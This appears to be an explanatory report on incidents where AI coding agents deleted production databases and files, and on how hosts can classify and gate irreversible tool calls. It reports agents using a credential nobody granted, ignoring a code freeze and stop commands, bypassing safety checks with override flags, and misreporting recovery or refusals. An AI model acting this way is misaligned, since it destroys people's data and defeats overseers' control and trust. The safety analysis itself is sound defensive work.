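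Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those that held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of migrations that lacked the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two tables were not recreated.

A rule that judges commands by their verb would probably have let this one run, because `diff` normally compares things without changing them. The danger was in one argument, which set a live database as the disposable shadow database. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the live and shadow databases, but the command could run despite the warning. A host could have caught the mistake without a model by comparing the shadow address with a list of live ones.

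Since version 6.15, Prisma has also refused to run its most destructive commands for any agent it detects until a person consents. Earlier in July, Prisma (2026) extended this check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`, whose name at least makes the possible data loss clear.

Backups saved only part of the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

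### 48,218 files, September 2026

Another developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. It was supposed to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went well. The last required replacing an old test copy, so the agent wrote a Python script to delete it.

The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live files. The script avoided symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link, as Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were live.

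A rule matching the command name `python` could have triggered an approval prompt, but the developer would then have seen a script that appeared to handle links carefully. A model checking for consent would have concluded that the developer had given it, because deleting the old copy was part of the job. The only error, in both the agent's judgment and its script, was about how far the deletion would reach. A dry run that followed the same links would have listed 55,550 files instead of the 7,332 the developer expected.

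Git couldn't restore the files because the script had also deleted Git's stored file contents and history. Only an index of 7,221 file paths survived. Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that nobody has published how much the developer recovered.

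### A Terraform destroy on AWS, reported in March 2026

Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a new website to AWS and have it share infrastructure with his existing site, DataTalks.Club. Claude Code advised against sharing, but he went ahead to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. Tom's Hardware reported what happened next in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

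Grigorev had forgotten to supply Terraform's state file, its record of what already existed, so Terraform began creating duplicates. He stopped it partway, asked Claude Code to identify the duplicates, and then supplied the missing file. He expected the agent to finish removing the duplicates. Instead, it ran Terraform's destroy command on the state file's contents, which included both websites.

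Almost any rule list would flag the word "destroy", but the agent and its user, Grigorev, had different ideas of what the operation covered. Reviewing the plan would have shown that DataTalks.Club's database was among the objects to be deleted. Grigorev admitted he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive operations himself.

The operation deleted a database with two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped him restore the data within about a day. He has since planned to test database restores regularly and to turn on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.

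### Two cases from Anthropic's log

In one case in Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. A rule for deleting remote branches would have caught the command. The agent misjudged the scope of the request, and asking the user would have settled whether it included the server.

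In the other case, "cancel my job", the agent chose a job by its name. A rule that permits cancelling jobs would have allowed this, but looking up the job's owner could have prevented the mistake. Anthropic lists both as actions that Claude Code's auto mode should block, but doesn't report what anyone lost or recovered.

### Four kinds of failure

Four kinds of failure caused the losses, and some cases involved more than one. The table shows how much each classification method could have helped.

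| Failure | Examples | Tool labels | Rule lists | Model judging in context | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Opus 5 migration; cancelled job; PocketOS | No | Only if a rule names the protected target | Yes, if it can identify the target | Yes, if it names the target |
| Wider scope than believed | Junctions; Terraform; remote branches | No | Can flag the command, but not its reach | Sometimes | Yes |
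| Wrong belief about recovery | Replit; PocketOS; Terraform | No | No | Only if it can check the backups | Rarely |
| Recognised danger, but nothing to stop the call | PocketOS; Replit | Only if the host enforces them | Yes, if the host enforces them | Yes, if it can block | Only if someone must approve it |

In some cases, the agent ran a command on the wrong target that would have been reasonable on another. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that picked up a production database's address from the settings in its working folder. The Prisma command it ran would have done no damage on a local database. A system can tell the two targets apart by checking a list of production addresses, or by using a judging model that has access to one, but not from a label or the command's verb.

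Deleting a user's home folder is a common version of this mistake. In a case that Willison (2025) quotes, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the entire home folder. A rule based on the command's verb would have flagged it, but a tired user could easily approve it after reading only the three harmless folder names. In another case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the home folder for a temporary backup.

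**Wider scope than believed.** The agent starts in the right place but affects more than anyone expects. Previews help most, because the number of affected objects often reveals the mistake. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had redirected personal folders to a second drive reports that OpenAI's Codex wiped about 240 GB there. As with the junctions, the folder's name didn't show everything connected to it.

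**Wrong belief about recovery.** The Replit agent wrongly ruled out a rollback. The opposite mistake, assuming that lost data can be recovered, is more dangerous before an action. Grigorev counted on snapshots that the destroy operation also removed, and the developer in the junctions case had a local Git history that the script could reach. Before relying on a backup, a host needs to check whether the same call or credential could destroy it. A preview can show this if it lists the backups to be deleted, but most list only the main target.

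Recovery can also depend on whether the storage volume or only the data on it was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had accidentally deleted part of a database's contents asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS received. The reply was that the situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself, which Railway's safeguards cover. A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes does not help recover tables deleted from a volume that still exists.

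**The danger was recognised, but nothing blocked the call.** PocketOS's agent had instructions against destructive commands, and Replit's was under a code freeze. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to stop as it deleted and archived hundreds of her emails, but it carried on, according to TechRadar. A deny rule in the host works even if the model ignores its instructions.

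Some tools have a safety check but also show the agent how to bypass it. Madden describes a request to change one database field that ended with 87 dropped tables. The settings file pointed at production, and Prisma blocked the command with an error message that included the flag for ignoring data loss. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped it. Claude Code's classifier failed in a related way. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but treated a vague remark as consent.

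### How far to trust the accounts

Most of these accounts come from one party. The Opus 5 case and the loss of 48,218 files each rest on an anonymous Reddit user's post, and the developer who lost the files later deleted his or her post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, an early report of that loss, uses the word "allegedly" to describe it. The PocketOS case is better documented because the customer and the cloud provider both published accounts, which agree on the request, the token and the recovery. When Tom's Hardware reported that recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane doesn't mention whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so there may have been no prompt, or someone may have carelessly approved one.

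Business Today's retelling, *It took 9 seconds* (2026), reports that the PocketOS agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", but Crane's account contains no such command. The difference matters for classification because an agent that misreads a request to delete needs a different safeguard from one that deletes without any request.

Several accounts also rely on the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had violated, which he presents as a confession. The model generated that list after the event, in reply to a question that presupposed a fault. The list may be accurate, but it isn't a record of what caused the earlier request. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked", but it also wrongly said that the rollback was impossible. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user's report about Google's Antigravity, the agent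 professes "infinite shame, regret, and guilt", which doesn't explain why it deleted the files.

The PocketOS confession doesn't fit its own evidence very well. It quotes a rule against destructive git commands that the user hasn't requested, but deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The agent may have broken the spirit of the rule, but stricter wording might have made a difference, which the confession doesn't mention.

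An explanation like this is still useful as a list of things to check. If the agent writes that it never looked up which environment used the volume, investigators can check that against the log of its tool calls. Wisp's investigation worked this way, ruling out automated systems by reading every database-related workflow file before turning to the agent's session. Skipping this step can lead people to blame the wrong system. One developer reported that Claude Code was discarding his uncommitted work every ten minutes, then found that a tool he had built was doing it.

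Nobody has published a count of comparable runs that did no harm, so these cases can't show how often agents destroy data. They are also a skewed sample, because a wiped company database usually attracts more attention than a lost folder or a near miss. Most cases involve Claude models, but that could reflect how many programmers use them. Reports about Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity show that the problem isn't confined to one company.

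### The agent's judgment or the permissions around it

One view is that the agent's judgment was mainly at fault. Railway's API carried out an authenticated request, as it had done for automated scripts for years. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift, and often continues after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. In the PocketOS case, the agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task and used it to delete something without checking what it was. A competent engineer with access to the file containing that credential would be unlikely to do the same.

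The opposing view is that agents will make mistakes, so the people who build and configure the surrounding systems are responsible for limiting the damage. Madden calls these losses tool failures. Crane describes his case as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and argues that safety rules in a prompt are only advisory. Others put more of the responsibility on the user. The Daily WTF criticises PocketOS for storing such a powerful token in its code, and Antipov attributes the Opus 5 loss to both unrestricted access and the agent's error.

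Each of these parties has an interest in the answer. Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway was defending its product, and Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma. Readers can still judge their proposals by whether they would have prevented the losses.

Tighter permissions and separate backups would have prevented or sharply reduced nearly all of these losses. A token limited to staging would have protected PocketOS, a separate production database would have protected Lemkin, and an account without write access would have protected the Opus 5 developer's tables. These measures work even when the agent is wrong. Better judgment would have prevented the same losses, but a company can't test a model's judgment in every situation it might meet, whereas checking a token's limits takes a minute.

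Crane also wants destructive API calls to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would break the automated scripts that delete resources unattended every day. Railway instead delays deletions by two days, which keeps the scripts working and gives the owner time to notice. A delay suits storage better than personal data that a company has to erase promptly.

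An agent's judgment still matters when its permissions are restricted. The developer with the junctions had asked for a deletion, so the agent needed permission to delete something. Restricting an agent's tools also works only if the agent uses no others. The PocketOS agent found a token on disk and used it to bypass the interfaces Railway had designed for safe use, although Abdelwahab claims that the predefined tools of Railway's MCP server make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Anthropic's log describes the same behaviour in an agent that began searching settings files for other tokens after an authentication error. Narrow permissions protect against such an agent only if they cover every credential it can find.

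## How are reversibility, cost and reach combined into one decision?

Narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but the host still has to decide how to handle each call they allow. A call may be permanent, cost nothing and reach nobody, and the host has to combine those facts into one response.

### Four ways to combine the facts

The simplest method is to base the decision on the worst property alone. Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by its most serious effect, and by default their software asks the user about any call classed R2 (compensable) or higher. A second method adds up a weighted score for each property. A third uses a table to combine the risk of a call with how clearly the user authorised it, as Codex's reviewer does. A fourth applies the first matching rule in an ordered list.

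Suppose a user asks an agent to email a customer a delivery date and buy a 25-euro printer cartridge. While doing this, the agent finds a cloud storage volume that looks unused and decides to delete it. The volume holds the only copy of some data.

For the weighted score, assume weights of 0.4 for irreversibility, 0.3 for cost and 0.3 for reach, with a prompt at 0.5 or above.

| Call | Irreversibility | Cost | Reach | Score |
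|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the volume | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Emailing the customer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Buying the cartridge | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

For the ordered list, assume these rules:

1. Refuse to delete storage that the user hasn't named.
2. Run purchases under 30 euros.
3. Ask before any action that reaches an outsider.
4. Ask about everything else.

The four methods disagree about all three calls.

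| Method | Deleting the volume | Emailing the customer | Buying the cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst property decides | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Weighted score | Run | Ask | Run |
| Risk against authorisation | Refuse | Run | Run |
| Ordered rules | Refuse | Ask | Run |

The weighted score lets the most dangerous call through because the zeros for cost and reach lower the total. Raising the weight for irreversibility to 0.5 would fix this, but every irreversible action would then trigger a prompt, just as it does under the worst-property method.

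That mistake can't happen with the worst-property method, but the method ignores consent, so the user is asked about an email they have just requested. The table accounts for consent but works only if both risk and authorisation are judged correctly. The ordered list's result depends on the order of its rules. If rules 2 and 3 were swapped, the host would ask about the cartridge.

Real systems mix these methods. *POLAR* uses weights to score each step of an undo sequence, then bases the decision on the weakest step. Waghmare and Sufi use ordered rules to identify safer uses of a tool, and a call that matches no rule stays in the class set by the tool's worst effect.

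### Expected loss

None of these methods explains where the threshold for asking should be. One way to set it is to compare the expected loss with and without a prompt. Let

- *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted,
- *L* the loss that nobody could recover if it was,
- *d* the chance that the person asked would notice and stop it,
- *c* the cost of interrupting that person.

If the host runs the action without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, it pays *c*, and the loss still happens when the action is unwanted and the person misses it, which adds *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

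*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Reversibility, cost and reach all affect the decision by changing the loss, *L*. A tested backup reduces *L* from the value of the data to the work of restoring it. A purchase adds the part of the price that the seller won't refund, and a disclosure adds harm that nobody can undo.

The table applies the rule to two actions, with *c* at one dollar and invented values for the rest.

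| | Deleting a production database | Editing a tracked file |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *L* | 50,000 dollars | 20 dollars |
| *d* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *p* × *L* × *d* | 25 dollars | 1 cent |
| Decision | Ask | Run |

With these values of *p*, *d* and *c*, the host should ask whenever the unrecoverable loss exceeds 2,000 dollars. For a 25-dollar purchase with no refund, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 8%.

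Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. The chance that an action is unwanted varies with the agent, the task and the clarity of the request, and approval records are a poor guide to it because people approve mistakes too. The loss may include a customer's trust or harm to someone outside the company, and neither has an agreed monetary value. Measuring *d* requires planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones. The time an interruption takes is easier to estimate. The rule still gives a clear answer in the two examples, because the deletion is 25 times above the threshold and the edit 100 times below it, but for an action near the threshold its answer is little more than a guess.

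The value of *d* also falls as people see more prompts. For Anthropic's paid testers, it fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, asking about the database deletion is worth 2.50 dollars, and the threshold for asking rises to a loss of 20,000 dollars. The action is as dangerous as before, but the prompt protects less, so a host may need to do something other than ask.

Each prompt therefore adds to *c* by reducing the attention that later prompts receive. If those later prompts cover expected losses of 500 dollars, and one more prompt lowers *d* by 0.002, *c* rises by one dollar.

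### How rarity affects a filter

A classifier can give a better estimate of *p* for each call, but most of its alarms will be false if dangerous actions are rare. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The table applies these error rates to 10,000 actions.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
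|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

With 10 dangerous actions, about five in six blocked actions would be harmless, even though the classifier correctly allows about 99.6% of harmless actions. The calculation is illustrative because the two error rates come from different data sets, the second of which has only 52 actions. The numbers of dangerous actions in the table are assumptions.

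The classifier's answer is still informative. In the middle row, *p* is 0.001 before classification, rises to about 0.17 if the classifier flags the action, and falls to about 0.00017 if it doesn't. With *d* at 0.5 and *c* at one dollar, asking about a flagged action is worthwhile if the loss would exceed about 12 dollars. For an action the classifier has allowed, the threshold is nearly 12,000 dollars. So a host should still ask about the 50,000-dollar deletion after the classifier has allowed it, assuming the classifier is no more accurate on deletions than on other actions.

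### How common irreversible actions are

Most irreversible actions are ones the user wants, so their frequency isn't the same as *p*, but it measures how many calls could cause a permanent loss. The 0.8% in Anthropic's February 2026 usage study is about 8,000 of the calls sampled.

Claude made these ratings from the text around each call, such as the system prompt and the conversation so far, and could answer that something was impossible to infer. Anthropic checked the method against internal data where it could, but its researchers couldn't read customers' records because of privacy rules. They also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones or link separate calls into sessions.

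Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many sessions. If these calls were spread evenly and independently, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so many coding sessions may contain none.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools and used download counts to estimate usage. Tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer.

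This doesn't mean that irreversible actions more than doubled, because editing a file counts as modifying something, and a download doesn't show that an agent called the tool. Stein rates stakes by how consequential decisions are in the occupation a tool supports, so the rating doesn't distinguish a large trade from a small one. Anthropic's figure is the more direct estimate of irreversibility.

### How well people and models rate consequences

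Researchers at Apple and the University of Washington made an early attempt to rate actions on several dimensions in *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024). They held workshops with 12 experts to classify the effects of actions in mobile apps. Their taxonomy has ten categories, including reversibility, effects on other people, the effect of repeating an action, and whether the user can verify that it worked. It also allows reversibility to change over time. For example, a user may be able to retract a message for two minutes, or cancel an order easily until it ships.

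They tied each overall rating to a response. An action with minimal impact could run automatically, one with moderate impact needed a confirmation or summary, and one with significant impact was left to the user. Pairs of annotators agreed on the overall level for 95.0% of actions but on reversibility for only 55.5%, so people may agree on what an agent should do without agreeing on why. However, most of the annotated actions were harmless browsing, which probably made the overall level easy to agree on.

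Language models were much less accurate at rating the overall level of impact. On 209 recordings chosen to include consequential actions, the best of five models matched the human rating 58% of the time, while always answering "moderate" would have matched it 49% of the time. The models often overestimated impact. For example, one rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

Those models are now old, and later work suggests that models recognise risks more often than they avoid them. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three tests built from the same 328 risky situations, generated with simulated tools. When the question described the risk in general terms, models recognised it more than 98% of the time. Given the full record of an agent's actions, they recognised it in 60% to 88% of cases. When they had to continue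 the task, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

Every situation in these tests was risky, so they don't measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "risky" would have scored perfectly on the first two. The results support using a separate reviewer. When Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model criticise each proposed action, helped by a general description of the situation, the share of safe outcomes rose to between 45% and 80%. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, but the disputed labels in OpenAI's more recent tests of Auto-review suggest that severity is still hard to rate.

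### Choosing the response

A host can do more than run a call or ask about it. Each response has its own cost and its own chance of preventing the loss, so a host can choose the one with the lowest total of

*c*ₘ + *p* × (1 − *d*ₘ) × *L*,

where *m* stands for the response.

| Response | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Notify afterwards | The user can undo the action | The effect is permanent |
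| Delay | The action can wait and somebody will check it | The action is urgent, or nobody looks |
| Preview | The extent is unclear and the tool can show it | Important effects lie outside the preview |
| Ask | The user knows something the host doesn't | The user has stopped reading prompts |
| Refuse | The possible loss is severe and consent is unclear | The user needs the action and has no other way to do it |

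*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a simulation. For each call, the controller estimates the chance of failure and the consequence, then compares running the call directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox and sending it to a person. Reversibility determines which of these options are available. For example, only reversible changes can go to the sandbox.

The table compares several ways of deciding which calls to check. All of them except the one in the first row used the same amount of computation.

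| Method | Tasks with serious harm | Calls sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the calls most likely to fail | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the calls with the worst consequences | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Check the calls with the highest chance × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Choose the response with the lowest total cost | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| The same, but with verification as the only check | 15.5% | 0% |

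Knowing how likely a call is to fail isn't enough, because a failed bank transfer can do far more harm than a failed search. The full method prevented nearly as much serious harm as multiplying the chance of failure by its consequence, while sending about 30% fewer calls to a person. The last row of the table suggests that most of the method's benefit comes from matching the response to how reversible the action is.

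The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each response works. It assumes that human approval stops 96% of failures, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted commands. When *CASEL* halved the effectiveness of every response, serious harm under the full method rose from 7.0% to 21.0% of tasks. The simulation also made 14% of actions irreversible, far above Anthropic's 0.8%. The ranking of the methods is therefore more credible than the percentages.

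A clarifying question can help more than a request for approval. In another simulation, *CASEL* left out part of the user's intent in 10% of actions. Asking what the user meant reduced serious harm from 18.5% to 8.4% of tasks with the same amount of computing. The simulation assumed that the question removed 95% of these errors.

An agent has to refuse an action before it makes the tool call. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents recognise when not to act, found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that the seat is available before it cancels the flight. If the host blocks the cancellation until that check is done, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

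### Why unknown actions get the strictest class

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4, although most tools in their registry change nothing. One reason to do this is that a few very harmful tools can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a fifth of unknown tools, roughly the share of R4 tools in the registry, could cause a loss of 50,000 dollars (an invented figure) and the rest were harmless. The average loss would be 10,000 dollars, and with *p* at 0.001 and *d* at 0.5, asking would be worth five dollars.

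One prompt can also prevent later ones, because somebody can then classify the tool. The strict default still burdens users when few tools are classified. Yao and colleagues calculated, for example, that it would lead to prompts in 82.6% of non-destructive pairings.

Some systems are more lenient with unfamiliar requests. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets limits for each task from records of similar ones. If a request fits no known category, the system permits every available tool and applies the loosest limits from any category. This avoids blocking unusual but legitimate work, though it weakens protection when the system has the least evidence about what is normal.

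### Small actions that add up

A rule that judges each call separately can miss a large loss made of small ones. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 files, one call at a time, and each would cost 20 dollars to replace. By the earlier calculation, asking about any one file is worth a cent, which is below the one-dollar threshold, so the host never asks. But a single misunderstanding of the request would make all the deletions wrong. Asking once about the whole batch is therefore worth 0.001 × 20,000 × 0.5 = 10 dollars, well above the threshold. A batch of 100 files would be enough to reach it.

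POLAR's weakest-step score has the same gap. Ten undo steps that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together. If the scores were independent chances of success, all ten would work only 35% of the time.

Payment limits solve this with running totals of money, and RATION does the same for other quantities. Du and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks an agent into restarting a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but enough of them keep the service offline. RATION counts all tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens (the units of text a model processes). It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so roughly one ordinary run in twenty would exceed that limit.

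When an agent reaches one of these limits, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. With a starting limit of ten changes, an agent that kept going would get six prompts in its first 100 changes, but none would force it to stop. If the user stated the limit, such as a maximum of three emails, the system blocks the call outright.

On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the share of prompt-injection attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. RATION also restricts tools and recipients, so this result doesn't show how much the running totals contributed. These were deliberate attacks, and an agent's own mistakes may accumulate differently.

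In *CASEL*'s simulation, adding a budget for cumulative risk raised the share of tasks with serious harm from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of compute. Once an agent had exhausted its budget, the controller used its checks on harmless calls late in the task. The simulation adds up the harm from separate failures, so it leaves out cases where earlier actions make later ones worse, such as repeated restarts that never give a service time to recover. A cumulative budget makes the most sense where the loss depends on the total or where every call follows from the same misunderstanding.

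*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a ledger of harm and uses the total to decide when to stop the agent. It sets the stopping point from past runs, which limits the average harm if future runs resemble them. The paper also tests giving the model that scores each call only the records that link private data to outgoing actions. Agents finished more tasks this way than when the model was given the full history, but a random selection of the same size helped about as much. The benefit may therefore come from the shorter history rather than from tracing where the data went.

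Some combinations of actions are dangerous even when no cumulative total grows large. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and another later writing related values into a different application, such as a contact's phone number into calendar notes. Each step can look reasonable on its own, and a host that keeps a separate history for each agent would not detect that the two are connected.
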